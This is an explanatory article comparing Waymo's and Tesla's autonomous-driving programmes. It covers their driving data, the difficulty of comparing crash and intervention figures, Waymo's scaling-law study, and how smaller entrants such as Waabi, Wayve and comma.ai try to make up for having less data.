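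Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a program called the Critic, which checks the millions of miles the company's cars drive each week for faults, from breaking a traffic law to braking uncomfortably. Other software labels the selected clips, and Waymo then retrains its models, tests them in simulation and reviews them for safety.

Waymo argues that there is no substitute for miles without a human driver, and calls improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone a "false summit". Waymo has an interest in this argument, since it has by far the most driverless miles. If a Tesla owner brakes for a child near the kerb, nobody finds out whether the software would have braked half a second later. But the braking still shows Tesla what a person would do, and Tesla collects such examples at almost no cost.

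### Service and safety in late 2026

Waymo served 14 cities by September 2026 (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates of its fleet add up to at least 3,600 cars (reproduced in Herger, 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*). In California alone, Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week in September, but its cars drove nearly half their miles without a passenger (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Cars without passengers earn no fares, but they collect driving data just as well.

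Tesla began its robotaxi (automated taxi) service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen supervised cars, and now has more than 1,300. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, reports that the service passed 10 million autonomous miles in early December 2026, but that Tesla did not say whether supervised miles count. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*, a Tencent News report on Tesla's third-quarter results, gives nearly 3.2 million kilometres (about 2 million miles) without a driver by the end of September. Reaching 10 million driverless miles nine weeks later would have required growth of about 20% a week. That is possible, since Tesla reported double-digit weekly growth, but the 10 million may also include supervised miles.

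For one week in October, Tesla's robotaxis drove more miles in Austin than Waymo's. Nationwide, Waymo still drove seven times as many miles as Tesla (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*).

Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance on similar streets, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The second figure compares about three crashes with the 58 predicted by the human benchmark. Even 271 million miles of driving include very few of the worst events, which limits the data available for training and for measuring safety.

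Outside researchers broadly agree. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, studied about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024 (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). It found 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, and 81% fewer injury crashes, than with human drivers. There were 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix and 35% fewer in San Francisco, but 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

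Waymo still has trouble with rare events. In November 2026 California barred its cars from freeways after they drove into work zones, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo paused freeway rides in every market (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). Waymo's safety comparison covers only surface streets, so its good results did not show that the cars were safe on freeways.

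### Why crash and intervention figures are hard to compare

Companies must report crashes involving automated cars to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Those reports include many minor bumps that a human driver would not report. Until 2025, for example, a robotaxi that scraped its underside on a car-park ramp counted as having crashed. About half of all ordinary crashes go unreported. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) cleaned the reports from 2021 to 2024 and judged that only 22% of 736 crashes were serious enough for a person to report.

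A widely repeated figure puts Tesla's robotaxi crash rate at about four times that of human drivers in similar conditions. It comes from the news site Electrek, which counted 14 reported crashes in roughly 800,000 miles in Austin. If only 22% of those crashes were comparable to the ones counted for human drivers, Tesla's rate would be slightly below the human rate. The comparable share is probably higher, because the 2025 rule change removed many trivial incidents from the reports. Fourteen crashes are too few to show whether the cars did better or worse than people.

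Tesla's own figures have the opposite problem. It reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, against one per 660,000 for the average American driver, a ratio of eight to one. In a letter to NHTSA, the Office of Senator Markey (2026) listed several flaws in such claims, drawing on a Reuters investigation:

- Tesla counted its own crashes in which an airbag went off, but compared them with national figures for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, many of them less severe.
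- It compared its fairly new cars with all cars on American roads. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that the average car in that comparison is more than 12 years old.
- It blamed FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the crash, while NHTSA uses 30 seconds.
- A crash that destroys the car's communications may send Tesla no data at all.

FSD's measured advantage depends on the baseline. Elluswamy reported a two-to-one advantage for FSD over manual driving. Tesla's *Article 39*, its evidence for a regulatory exemption, makes a fairer comparison with manually driven Teslas and reports 74 to 84% fewer automatic emergency-braking events under FSD. But owners choose when to switch FSD on, and an attentive owner may take over before the emergency brakes would act. All these results describe a person and a program working together, so they can't show how the program would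 perform alone.

Counts of interventions, the moments when a human supervisor takes over, depend even more on test conditions. Suppose one company tests in quiet suburbs and records a takeover every 20,000 miles, while another tests downtown, tells its supervisors to take over whenever they have any doubt, and records one every 2,000 miles. The first company's software may still be worse. A company can also improve its figure just by moving its tests to easier streets.

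Most companies do not publish enough data to calculate a crash rate. NHTSA does not require them to report miles, and IIHS found that only Waymo supplied its driverless mileage voluntarily.

### What more driving data buys

*Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025), from Waymo, is the largest published measurement of the learning curve for driving. It used 447,000 hours of driving over 5.6 million miles, all with trained human drivers at the wheel. The models received five seconds of the positions and speeds of nearby road users, along with the road layout and traffic lights, but no raw video. They predicted how eight of those road users would move over the next 11 seconds.

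The researchers trained 84 models with between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, at seven levels of compute. As compute grew, the best loss fell along a power law with a floor, like the learning curve for data. For every tenfold increase in compute, it was best to make the model about 4.3 times larger and use about 2.8 times as many training examples.

Better prediction also led to better driving. Baniodeh and colleagues fine-tuned the models to control a car in 30-second simulated scenes, and counted a failure when the car collided or got well ahead of or behind where the human driver had been. Failures fell steadily as compute rose. This result looks more encouraging than that of the 2024 study, which found limits to adding data alone. The results may differ because Waymo enlarged the model along with the data. Both studies used simulators, though, and neither measured crashes on real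 roads.

The curve was already flattening at the largest budgets. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect the data was the cause, though Waymo may have been close to the limit of what anyone can predict about other drivers. They had cut each 30-second clip into about nine overlapping examples, so the 541 million examples contained a lot of repetition. The simplified inputs may also have left out useful clues, such as which way a pedestrian was looking.

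Driving models also seem to need a lot of data for their size. At the same compute budget, the best language model has about 50 times as many parameters as the best driving model, which is trained on more examples. One explanation the researchers offer is that most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of it to learn the less common manoeuvres. They note that performance in the 2024 study rose significantly when the training data included more rare scenarios. A company with fewer miles of driving data can therefore partly compensate by selecting its clips well.

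An entrant could afford to collect a dataset of 5.6 million miles. At an assumed $30 an hour, the 447,000 hours of driving would cost about $13 million in wages, plus the cars and sensors. But the dataset would include a falling mattress only about six times.

Cars also record the other road users around them. When Baniodeh and colleagues left out the Waymo car's own movements and trained only on those of other road users, ten miles of data were about as useful as two or three miles of the full data. An entrant might therefore learn from sensors mounted on delivery vans or buses, however well or badly those vehicles are driven. The study used only recordings from Waymo's own cars, though, and nobody has yet shown that this works with data from a mix of vehicles.

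### Entrants with less data

Smaller companies have tried to avoid Tesla's and Waymo's collection costs in several ways. Waabi, a Toronto company that Raquel Urtasun founded in 2021 to automate lorries, relies on simulation. Its researchers turn a recorded drive into a digital copy of the scene, with simulated camera and lidar readings, and then change what happens. From one recording of a car cutting in front of the lorry, they can make 1,000 versions by using ten values each for the car's speed, its distance from the lorry and the grip of the road.

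A good simulator has to let the surrounding traffic react to the self-driving vehicle. If the driving software brakes during a plain replay of recorded traffic, the cars behind carry on as they did in the recording, so the developer learns little about the consequences. Waabi reported in 2025 that its simulator was 99.7% realistic, by its own measure of how closely a simulated lorry's path matched a real one. An average like that mostly reflects ordinary driving, where a simulator has plenty of real records to copy.

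Simulation has the same weakness as generated text. A developer can simulate a mattress falling onto the road in a thousand ways without learning how often mattresses fall or how startled drivers react. Waymo also simulates tens of billions of miles, and it has more real events to base its simulations on than a small developer does.

In 2023 the London company Wayve trained GAIA-1, a model that generates driving video, on 4,700 hours of recordings, about 1% of the hours in Waymo's study. Companies can also start with models trained on video that their own cars didn't record. Nvidia trained its Cosmos models on 20 million hours of many kinds of video, released them with open weights in 2025, and named Waabi among the first users. This is transfer learning, as with small languages in speech recognition, and it also depends on a large firm giving its weights away. Waymo does something similar,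 using a model trained with Google's Gemini to interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand after a crash.

comma.ai, an American startup, gets its customers to pay for data collection. It sells a small device with cameras that attaches to the windscreen of an ordinary car and takes over steering and speed on many models, while the owner supervises. The device sends driving records back to the company for training. By 2025 its users had driven over 100 million miles, enough to meet the falling mattress about a hundred times. Wayve plans to reach customers' cars through carmakers, beginning with Nissan in 2027.

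There is little independent evidence on these companies. In 2020 the American magazine Consumer Reports gave the driver-assistance system from comma.ai, a tiny firm, 78 out of 100, compared with 69 for General Motors' Super Cruise and 57 for Tesla's Autopilot. But the score included credit for things like checking that the driver was paying attention, and it is weak evidence of how well a system would drive without one. There is no outside crash study of Wayve or Waabi comparable to the one of Waymo.

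### Has the bigger fleet won?

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that the company's fleet will be decisive. He said Tesla needed about 10 billion miles of FSD driving to reach safe unsupervised driving, up from an earlier figure of 6 billion. The arithmetic of rare events supports his argument, and so does Tesla's rapid recent growth. Waymo took ten years to drive its first 10 million autonomous miles, while Tesla's robotaxis took about a year and a half.

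But FSD passed 10 billion miles in 2026 without producing the promised result. In October, with more than 13 billion miles recorded, Tesla was still promising unsupervised driving in customers' cars for the following year (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*). Either the threshold was too low or Tesla needed something else more than miles.

Waymo's engineers hold the second view, crediting their extra sensors, detailed maps, long experience operating without a driver, and a separate program that checks every planned movement before the car makes it. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that even the best AI models still produce false output, and that a car cannot start over after a mistake the way a user can reload a page.

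So far the evidence favours Waymo's view. With about a fiftieth of FSD's miles, it has the larger driverless service and the only crash record that outsiders have been able to check in detail. Sensors may not be the whole reason, because Waymo started in 2009 and has had a great deal of money, including a $16 billion funding round in February 2026. But Tesla also has a great deal of money, and spent $2.76 billion on research and development across all its products in the third quarter of 2026. Nor does money guarantee success, since General Motors spent over $10 billion on its robotaxi company, Cruise, before it stopped funding the service in 2024.

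For a startup, the size of Tesla's fleet looks like a smaller obstacle than the cost of proving that a car is safe. Wayve raised over $1 billion in 2024 and Waabi raised $200 million, and a company can get training data from simulation, open models or its customers. But human drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles, so to show that its cars cause fewer deaths, a company has to run them for hundreds of millions of miles without a driver, and it can't simulate or buy those miles.
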